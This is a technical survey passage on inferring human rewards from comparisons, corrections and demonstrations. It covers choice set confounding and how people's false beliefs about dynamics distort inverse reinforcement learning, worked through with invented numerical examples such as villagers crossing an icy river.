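Even a learner that knows every choice set exactly can go wrong when people with different tastes see different sets. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this *choice set confounding*. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Some people choose between a cat and a dog, while others are also offered a fish, which nobody wants. Cat people get the set without a fish three times out of four, and dog people get it one time in four.

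| | Cat and dog | Cat, dog and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choosers who are dog people | 50% | 90% |
| Observed share choosing a dog | 50% | 70% |
| Share if the whole population chose from this set | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The fish affects nobody's choice, but when it is in the set, the chooser is more likely to be a dog person. Someone who saw only the sets and the choices might therefore conclude that a fish makes dogs more attractive.

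Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem for chatbots when users write the prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and are more likely than other users to prefer them. As a made-up example, suppose half of all users are experts, who prefer jargon 75% of the time, and the other half prefer it 25% of the time. If experts supply 80% of the comparisons between jargon and plain language, jargon wins 65% of them, although the average across users is 50%. A learner that pools these comparisons will favour jargon, even when the user isn't an expert.

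Choice set confounding requires both different tastes and sets that depend on the person. It is therefore less of a concern for a robot that learns from one user, even if it uses the user's earlier answers to choose the next pair. The probability of seeing the pair $Q$ and the answer $q$ is

$$P(Q, q \mid r, \text{past answers}) = P(Q \mid \text{past answers})\, P(q \mid Q, r)$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. It wouldn't cancel if a platform selected the pairs using information about the user's tastes that the learner didn't have.

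Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in two surveys of how San Franciscans travelled to work or the shops. The people who prepared the data had inferred each traveller's options from personal details. For example, they included walking if the destination was less than four miles away. At first, the presence of one option seemed to change how attractive the others were, and a model that allowed for this fitted much better (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Once the models included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

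Tomlinson and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to include people's characteristics in the reward model, which works if those characteristics fully account for their preferences. The second is to weight each choice in inverse proportion to the probability that the person would see that set. In the pet example, when the set is only a cat and a dog, a cat person's choice gets a third of the weight of a dog person's, which restores the correct figure of 62.5%. Weighting works only if everyone could have seen every set and the researcher knows what determined who saw which.

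When Tomlinson and colleagues applied the weights to hotel searches on Expedia, high prices appeared to put people off much less. Expedia presumably shows people hotels that suit them, so they can pick the cheapest, which makes price look more important than it is. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no data on what people choose from random lists of hotels, so they couldn't test it directly.

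If the learner writes its own queries, a simpler remedy is to assign them to people at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this removes the confounding but not the differences in taste, so the average may still suit some users badly. Under random assignment, people may also have to judge answers they don't understand.

### Feedback that brings back an implicit set

Many other kinds of feedback look as simple as a comparison, but the learner has to guess what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues model several of these kinds of feedback. An edit to a chatbot's reply works like a physical correction to a robot's movement.

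| Feedback | What the learner observes | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, praise or punishment | One trajectory and the person's verdict | What the person expected to see |
| Correction or edit | The original and the changed version | Which other changes the person could have made |
| Switching the robot off | When the person pressed the switch | Whether the person was watching, and what else they could have done |

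Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they model praise and punishment as comparisons between what the robot did and what the person expected. Suppose someone praises a robot after it spills three-quarters of the coffee. If the person expected it to spill all of it, the learner should assign a 73% probability to the person wanting the cup upright. If the learner wrongly assumes that the person expected no spill, it assigns only 5%.

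For corrections, the result depends on how the learner defines the choice set. Suppose a robot is about to spill the whole cup, and the beginner pushes its arm so that it spills only three-quarters. If the learner assumes that the beginner could have corrected the spill to any of the five levels, it assigns "keep upright" a probability of 12%. If it compares only the corrected trajectory with the original, the probability is 73%. Jeon and colleagues describe the second approach as a variant of corrections. It extracts less information from a skilled person, but it doesn't treat a clumsy person's failure to make a better correction as evidence of what they want.

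When people can choose how to give feedback, that decision is also a choice from a set. Jeon and colleagues call it a *meta-choice*. They simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better option. A learner that accounted for the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad.

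When a person can choose the type of feedback, the learner again risks assuming options that the person never considered. For example, a user may press the off switch because they don't know that they can correct the robot. Jeon and colleagues found that the learner had very inaccurate beliefs and high regret when it assumed a deliberate choice but the person had picked the type of feedback at random. When the person chose deliberately, it mattered much less whether the learner knew exactly how reliably they chose. A query that permits only a comparison avoids the problem.

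### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Demonstrations can carry more information, while comparisons have a known choice set, so several researchers use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) introduced DemPref, which Bıyık and colleagues developed further. The robot uses one or more demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then asks for comparisons to refine it.

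In simulations, learning from comparisons alone took 30 queries in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task to match one demonstration followed by 10 queries. More demonstrations didn't always help. Starting with three instead of one slowed learning in the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce.

Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal, keep low and avoid an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task significantly better after the combined method. After demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, so this is a realistic case of people who can't show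 what they want. But they didn't find the combined method significantly easier to use, partly because each query took about 45 seconds to generate.

Bıyık and colleagues argue for starting with demonstrations because a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, whereas the robot can choose better queries if it has already seen one. Their theorem states that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. The proof is sound for a single query but incomplete for a series, because the robot picks each query for its immediate benefit, which doesn't always produce the best series. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose the type of feedback, it also began with demonstrations and later switched to comparisons.

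The initial demonstration can still introduce a choice-set error. For example, a learner that assumes the coffee beginner chose among all five levels is only 12% sure of "keep upright" after the demonstration. If the beginner then says they prefer a spill of 0 to a spill of 1, the learner's belief rises to 88%. This one comparison corrects the error only because the learner allowed for mistakes. If it had assumed that the beginner never makes mistakes, it could have permanently ruled out the true reward.

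Bıyık and colleagues' formula for demonstrations multiplies the prior by $\exp(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi))$, where $\omega$ is a candidate set of reward weights, $\Phi(\xi)$ describes the demonstrated trajectory and $\beta^D$ is the β for demonstrations. The formula leaves out the denominator, which sums over the person's choice set. This is correct only if that sum is the same for every candidate reward. With the coffee rewards defined earlier, omitting it would leave the learner at 50% after an expert's perfect demonstration and at 0.2% after the beginner's. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues used a $\beta^D$ of 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons, which limits the influence of both the demonstration and this error.

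The robot also needs a good rule for choosing queries. An earlier method, *volume removal*, looks for pairs where the robot is most unsure which option the person will choose. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query by this standard, although the answer is worthless. They instead choose the query with the largest expected information gain:

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

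The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$ to the query $Q$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A query that compares two identical trajectories scores zero. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants found the queries chosen this way significantly easier to answer.

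Merker and colleagues address a different weakness of starting with demonstrations. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The robot could then infer that the teacher doesn't mind how close it comes to people. Their method identifies the features that the demonstrations neglected, discards what the robot inferred about them, and focuses its queries on those features. In simulations, it earned 13% more reward than the standard method after five queries and 11% more after ten.

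Their robot can also reduce inattention by telling people what to look at, with a message such as "I'm uncertain about how to handle" the distance to people. In a study with 12 participants, the new starting belief and the message each significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and told the robot which feature was neglected.

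Directing people's attention can also remove information. If participants judge two trajectories only by the distance to people, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the messages helped at first, but the inferred reward later got worse. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the message as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

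## What do a person's false beliefs about the environment do to rewards inferred from actions?

Villagers can reach the market by walking across a frozen river or by taking a longer road. Getting across the ice is worth 1 to them, the road is worth 0.5, staying at home is worth 0, and falling in is worth −L, where L = 2. They believe that the ice holds with probability q = 0.9, but the true probability is p = 0.5. These figures, like those in the coffee example, are made up. The villagers therefore value crossing at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the road. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, they cross with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

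A learner watches many villagers make this choice, each for the first time. It knows that they considered both routes, knows β and the value of everything except falling in, and has measured the ice. It also assumes that the villagers know how strong the ice is, which would make crossing worth 0.5 − 0.5L to them. They cross 73% of the time, which fits only L = −0.4, so the learner concludes that they would rather fall into the river than stay at home.

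The general rule takes two lines to derive. Write $\hat{L}$ for the inferred loss. The learner chooses it so that crossing is worth as much under the true risk as it was to the villagers under the risk they believed in:

$$p - (1-p)\hat{L} = q - (1-q)L$$

The right-hand side equals $1 - (1-q)(L+1)$, and the left-hand side has the same form, so

$$\hat{L} + 1 = (L+1)\,\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The difference in reward between getting across and falling in is L + 1. The learner multiplies this difference by the ratio of the believed risk to the true risk. That ratio is one fifth, so a difference of 3 shrinks to 0.6, and the learner infers a loss of −0.4, which is a gain. The inferred loss becomes a gain whenever the ratio is below 1/(L + 1), which is one third for these villagers. The result does not depend on β, and more data only make the learner more confident in this wrong answer. A villager who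 knew the true risk would be about 109 times as likely to make a single crossing if the loss were −0.4 as if it were the true 2.

People who overestimate the risk cause the opposite error. If the ice holds nine times in ten but the villagers think it holds half the time, the learner infers a loss of 14 and avoids ice that is worth crossing. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates overconfident people, who underestimate how often a move goes astray.

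On the original river, a robot that acts on the inferred reward copies the villagers' mistake. It values crossing at 0.7 instead of the true −0.5, so it loses 1 compared with taking the road. The robot can do worse than the villagers when it uses the inferred reward somewhere new. Suppose a sign on another river warns that the ice holds only one time in five. If the villagers believe the sign, they value crossing at −1.4 and take the road. The robot values crossing at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so it crosses.

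### Learning the beliefs first

Given q = 0.9, the learner would infer L correctly. Reddy and colleagues therefore estimate people's beliefs on tasks where the reward is already known, then use those beliefs to infer the reward on other tasks. Suppose the learner is told that villagers carrying nothing lose 2 by falling in. From their crossing rate of 73%, it infers that q = 0.9. It then observes that villagers with cameras cross only 27% of the time. Using q = 0.9, it infers that they lose 6 by falling in with a camera. If it had assumed that the villagers knew the true risk, it would have inferred a loss of 0.4.

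The river has one unknown probability, but a person steering a vehicle has beliefs about what every control does in every situation. Reddy and colleagues link those beliefs to actions through Q-values. In state $s$, the person takes action $a$ with a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that follows the Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. The Q-values come from the same equation as before, with the believed dynamics as $T$ and a particular choice of $V$:

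$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

This is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in a state, and it turns the equation for Q into the *soft Bellman equation*.

Algorithms usually learn dynamics from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Those records are no help here, because the state that followed shows what the environment did and not what the person expected. The evidence about beliefs lies in which action the person took in which state. The algorithm looks for a set of Q-values for each training task $i$, and a single $T$ shared by all the tasks, that minimise

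$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

$D_i$ contains the person's actions on task $i$. The first term is small when the Q-values make those actions likely. In the second term, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises it. $T$ appears only in the second term. The actions determine the Q-values, and the algorithm then searches for the beliefs that would produce those Q-values from the known reward.

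Inferring a person's beliefs about the dynamics from only one training task can go badly wrong. Suppose a person is trying to steer to a target in the middle of a map. The algorithm can explain every keypress by assuming the person expected that key to take them straight to the target. This assumed belief fits the data but has nothing to do with what the person thinks the keys do.

One remedy is to use several tasks. If the person presses "left" in the same place when the target is to the west and "up" when it is to the north, the belief that "left" always leads to the target no longer fits. The other remedy is a prior that ties beliefs to the true dynamics:

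$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} T^{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a^{\text{int}})\, f(a^{\text{int}} \mid s, a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the person took and $a^{\text{int}}$ is the action they would have taken if they had understood the controls. The algorithm learns only $f$, which describes how the person mixes up the available actions. Someone who presses "left" and expects to go up has confused two available actions, so $f$ can represent the error.

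This prior can't describe the villagers, though, because it requires their beliefs about crossing to be a mixture of what really happens on the ice and on the road. In any such mixture, falling in is still as likely as getting across, and crossing never looks better than taking the road. The prior therefore suits people who have confused the controls better than people who misjudge a risk.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users moving around a seven-by-seven grid where any square could be the target. The users misunderstood what the four direction keys did but otherwise chose well. The estimates of their beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The prior helped when the users had mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, and had varying effects when the mix-up differed from square to square. In another test, the simulated user thought the arrow keys set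 an object's velocity, when they set its acceleration, and so kept overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly recovered this belief, including the user's disregard for inertia.

They then used the grid to infer rewards. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumed the users understood the keys failed to learn what they wanted. When the researchers gave the same algorithm the estimated beliefs, it learned accurate rewards, as measured by how much true reward a policy trained on them collected. This shows that correcting the beliefs can correct the inferred reward, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated users planned almost perfectly according to their beliefs and the algorithm had 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

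### Do real people act on the wrong physics?

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game's nine landing sites served as tasks with known rewards, and each player attempted each task five times. To keep the search manageable, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, varying engine power, game speed and other settings, and estimated which versions best explained the players' actions.

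The players behaved as though the game ran more slowly than it did. They seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground. The researchers built an assistant that used the slower physics to work out where a player expected the craft to go after each key press. The assistant then took whichever action came closest to that result in the real game.

With this help, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. They went from 18 actions per minute to 84, which let them steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. The craft's average speed fell by 30%. On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

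The assistant clearly worked, but this is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Nobody could check the estimated beliefs against the real ones, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player thinks about gravity. Comparing the assistant with one built on another slow version of the game would have helped to separate these explanations. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. This distinction may not matter for inferring rewards, since the learner needs to know which dynamics guided the choice. But the study didn't infer the players' rewards, so the evidence that the method corrects inferred rewards comes only from the simulated grid.

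The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the learner collects its data. A villager who falls through the ice twice will presumably change their beliefs about it. The Lunar Lander players had already practised, and when playing without help they rated their improvement at only 3.08 out of 7, so their beliefs were probably close to fixed over the 45 rounds they played.

### Can the learner infer rewards and beliefs together?

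Known rewards are a strong requirement, because a learner that had them for every task would have nothing left to infer. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice leaving them out usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. We can see why in the river example, where each row of this table predicts a crossing rate of exactly 73%.

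| Believed chance that the ice holds | Loss from falling in |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 5 |

Even the opposite tastes fit the same choices. Someone might dislike getting across (−1), dislike the road half as much (−0.5) and enjoy falling in (+2). If they believe the ice holds with probability 0.77, they also cross 73% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's beliefs, biases and reasoning ability. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This holds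 because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

An obvious reply is that such planners are absurd and that a sensible learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the policy, so the policy's own length is roughly the minimum. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

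- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They argue that a realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The claim that the reward can be reversed is better supported. Putting a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program barely longer, so simplicity can't be used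 to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

The result depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first. The theorem also allows any planner, whereas the villagers plan sensibly and are wrong about a single number. Assuming this kind of planner rules out the absurd explanations but leaves every row of the table. A preference for simplicity would probably make the inference worse here, since the first row reuses a probability that the learner has already measured.

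### Would more environments help?

Even when people know the environment and plan well, inverse reinforcement learning has another, better-known ambiguity. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but to different behaviour in another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on such results with algorithms that choose the environments for demonstrations, to minimise how many the expert has to give.

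These results assume that people's beliefs are right in every environment. Suppose the villagers always think that the risk is a fifth of what it really is. Then (1 − q)/(1 − p) is one fifth on every river, and the learner infers a loss of −0.4 however thick the ice is. Because the inferred loss is the same on every river, the learner has no reason to suspect a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that observing more environments need not resolve an ambiguity caused by irrationality.

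Changing the rewards by known amounts is more useful. Suppose the learner pays the villagers a bonus of 0.1 for arriving by road. The log-odds of crossing fall by 0.1β, and the crossing rate drops from 73% to 62%. If it instead pays the bonus for getting across the ice, the log-odds rise by only 0.1βq, because the villagers expect to collect the money only if the ice holds. The crossing rate rises to 81%. Dividing the size of the second change in log-odds by the size of the first gives q = 0.9, without the learner needing to know β or L. But the learner must assume that the villagers weigh the bonus by their believed chance of getting it, and it can't infer this from the same data.

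### What the joint methods assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice or a plausible desire. Every method that infers rewards and beliefs together relies on one, though it may be hard to spot among the equations.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for three kinds of mistake. A person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, may give in to temptation because they discount the future, or may choose noisily. The learner computes a joint posterior over these traits and the person's tastes. In one example, someone takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café, and the posterior keeps several explanations. If the person was sure that the noodle shop was open, the route is strong evidence that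 they like noodles. If they didn't think it was open, the route is not evidence about their taste for noodles, and the learner needs another explanation, such as a wish to avoid the doughnut shop on the direct route.

The prior then has a lasting influence. Evans and colleagues give each trait a uniform prior over a limited range. If a learner does the same on the river, with q anywhere from 0 to 1 and L from 0 to 10, its belief about L settles on a distribution proportional to 1/(1 + L), however many villagers it watches. The middle half of this distribution runs from 0.8 to 5. Its median is 2.3, which is close to the true value of 2 only because the range happened to suit the villagers. If the range for L goes up to 100, the median becomes 9.

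Evans and colleagues checked whether their model's inferences were reasonable by comparing them with people's. They asked 40 people to explain the roundabout route and 31 to explain another. For both routes, the model's three leading explanations matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above self-control problems. This is evidence that the model's assumptions match those people make about one another, but it can't establish that those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

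Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set up the problem with three unknowns: the reward, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics. The probability of a demonstration is a product over its steps,

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where the policy π depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, and $P$ is the true dynamics. Their algorithm adjusts all three to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. In the experiments, however, they assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, which leaves two unknowns.

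That assumption suited their goal of learning from few demonstrations. In their test, a simulated traveller crossed a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. A traveller who avoids the forest leaves few records of what happens there, but the detour suggests that moving through it is difficult. Using this clue, the algorithm estimated both the dynamics and the traveller's policy more accurately than methods that estimated the dynamics separately. On the icy river, the same clue misleads the learner, which observes that half the villagers who cross fall in, sets both p and q to 0.5, and again arrives at a loss of −0.4. When Reddy and colleagues used a variant of this algorithm to infer rewards and false beliefs together on their grid, it did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

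In a Bayesian method, the designer can assume that the person's beliefs are close to the truth without making them identical. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat{P}$ that maximise the average of

$$\log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$$

over the demonstrations. The first term rewards explaining the person's actions. The second rewards beliefs that predict what really happened, and λ represents how accurate the designer thinks the person is. Without the second term, Wei and colleagues explain, a learner can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They say that their prior eases the problem "to some extent".

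For the villagers, it leads to the wrong answer. Every row of the table explains the crossings equally well, so the first term is the same for all of them. The second term therefore determines the estimate, which is q = 0.5 and L = −0.4 for any λ above zero. Requiring that falling in be no better than staying at home would move the estimate to L = 0, still well short of 2. So λ is a poor way to express doubt about a person's beliefs unless the designer also knows something about the reward. Wei and colleagues used it for a different purpose, to train policies that hold up outside the demonstrated situations. A large λ helps with that because the algorithm then plans against the worst dynamics compatible with the data. Their methods outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots.

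Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, whose beliefs they can't ask about. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models a foraging animal as acting optimally under possibly wrong beliefs about its surroundings, and infers those beliefs along with the animal's rewards and costs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movement and recovers a simulated agent's beliefs, rewards and costs. The approach relies mainly on the assumption that the animal plans optimally given its beliefs. The simulated agent was built to plan this way, so the test doesn't show what happens when an animal plans suboptimally.

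### Recovering beliefs from known goals

More recent work has made the most progress where the goal is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning the game. The researchers could treat the reward as known, since a server presumably wants to win, and they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

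Several theorists have studied this reversed problem for artificial agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a large set of simple goals, anyone who knows its policy and goals can extract a model of the environment from them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) weakens the performance requirement, because agents don't perform equally well at everything, and recovers individual parts of the model from goals that depend on them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem about agents with known utility that adapt to changes in their environment. If the agent never falls short of the best policy by more than δ, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the environment, and the error shrinks to zero as δ does.

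These theorems apply to agents that perform well, so the model they recover is close to the truth. False beliefs are the hard case because they make the agent perform poorly. The villagers lose 0.73 on average compared with always taking the road, and the theorems can't be used to infer what such people believe.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) concerns people who decide how much costly information to gather before they choose, and it allows for false beliefs. In its simplest case, an economist can recover one part of their utility and the cost of information even if their prior beliefs are wrong and unknown. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can recover only some features of the other part. Once the whole utility function is known, the economist can infer the beliefs from the choices. Reddy and colleagues also needed to know the reward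 before they could learn the beliefs.

A learner that can't determine the exact reward may still be able to choose an action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take under any of the models of the world that fit its behaviour. We can treat the villagers' reward similarly. Suppose the learner assumes only that falling in is no better than staying at home, so L is at least 0. On the original river, crossing is then truly worth 0.5 − 0.5L, which is never more than the road is worth, so the robot can take the road without knowing L. On ice that holds nine times in ten, the better route depends on whether L is below 4, and the villagers' crossing rate is consistent with values both above and below 4.

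## Does a small error about believed dynamics cause only a small error in the reward?

A small error about believed dynamics can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The villagers on the icy river were badly wrong about the ice, but suppose instead that it holds 99% of the time and they believe it holds 99.5% of the time. Their loss from falling in is still L = 2. A learner that assumes they know the true risk again scales the difference in reward between getting across and falling in by the ratio of the believed risk to the true one. That ratio is now one half, so the difference shrinks from 3 to 1.5 and the learner infers L = 0.5, a quarter of the true loss.

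The same half point does little harm when accidents are common.

| True chance that the ice holds | Believed chance | Inferred loss (the true loss is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 1.97 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.85 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 100% | −1 |

In the last row, the villagers think an accident is impossible, and the learner concludes that falling in is as good as getting across. Rearranging the formula for the inferred loss shows why the rows differ so much:

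$$\hat{L} - L = -\frac{L+1}{1-p}\,(q-p)$$

On any one river, the error in the inferred loss is proportional to the error in the belief, q − p. But the multiplier is 6 when the ice holds half the time and 300 when it holds 99% of the time, and it grows without limit as accidents become rarer. So no single standard of accuracy for beliefs is good enough on every river.

The mistake does no harm on the river where the learner made it. With L = 0.5, a robot values crossing at 0.985 instead of the true 0.97, and both are better than the road's 0.5. On another river, where the ice holds 70% of the time, the robot values crossing at 0.55 and chooses it over the road. Crossing there is really worth 0.1, so the robot gets 0.4 less than it would have by taking the road.

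### A tiny difference in behaviour, a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's real probability to its probability under the model. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

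Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any model, any dataset and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state and under every candidate reward. Each action in the dataset was the most likely one for this person, yet the squared distance between their true reward parameters and the inferred ones is more than half the largest squared distance possible.

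Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. They prefer low numbers but have a fixation on a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so their behaviour is nearly what the learner's model predicts. But their probability density is highest there, which makes 1 technically their most likely choice. When the learner sees them pick 1, it wrongly infers that they like high numbers.

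Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed data. A typical sample of this person's choices would look nothing like that dataset. The theorem also allows any quirk, so it doesn't show that a false belief about dynamics could produce one like this.

### A bound on the error

Their Theorem 3 is more encouraging:

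$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, while $\pi^*$ is the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the learner's model of it. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound on the squared error is linear in the KL divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

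The theorem requires that a unique value of the reward parameters θ best explains the data under the person's real policy. It also requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ, meaning that in every state and for every action, the logarithm of the action's probability curves downwards as θ varies, with a curvature of at least c > 0.

With unlimited data, the argument is short. The learner chooses $\tilde\theta$ to fit the person's actions as well as its model can. Because of the curvature, the true parameter fits worse than $\tilde\theta$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. But at the true parameter, the model falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence, and $\tilde\theta$ can't fit better than perfectly. (The published proof takes a longer route and discards a term as if it were a KL divergence, which it generally isn't. The shorter argument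 reaches the same bound.)

The constant c measures how clearly behaviour reveals the reward, and it is very small in the river example. If L is the only unknown, the curvature is β²(1 − p)² times the probability of crossing times the probability of not crossing. With β = 5, ice that holds 99% of the time and possible losses from 0 to 10, c is about 0.00018. The villagers cross 91.9% of the time, and the learner's model with the true loss predicts 91.3%, so the KL divergence is only 0.0002. Multiplying this by 2/c gives the theorem's bound on the squared error, which is 2.3. The actual squared error is 1.5², or 2.25, so the bound holds but does not guarantee a small error. Even a learner with a perfect model would need to observe about 9,000 choices to tell a loss of 0.5 from a loss of 2.

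### The constant for false dynamics

For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues add a corollary. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a person and a model that both follow the soft Bellman equation and differ only in their dynamics. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest difference between the two sets of dynamics for any state and action, adding up the differences in probability over all next states. Then the average KL divergence is at most

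$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a one-step reward. With four actions and $R_{\max} = 1$, the constant is 800 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 80,000 when it is 0.99. The denominator makes it grow so fast because a false belief affects every later step, and a γ close to 1 gives those steps more weight.

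An error of half a percentage point, like the one on the ice, makes $\Delta_P$ = 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the corollary then allows a KL divergence as large as 8, at which the model gives the person's typical action about a three-thousandth of its real probability. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 would require a $\Delta_P$ below one in eight million. A tighter argument removes the factor $|\mathcal{A}|$, but this only divides the constants by four. These limits apply to the error in predicted behaviour, and the limit on the squared reward error is larger by a factor of 2/c.

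### Simulated and real people

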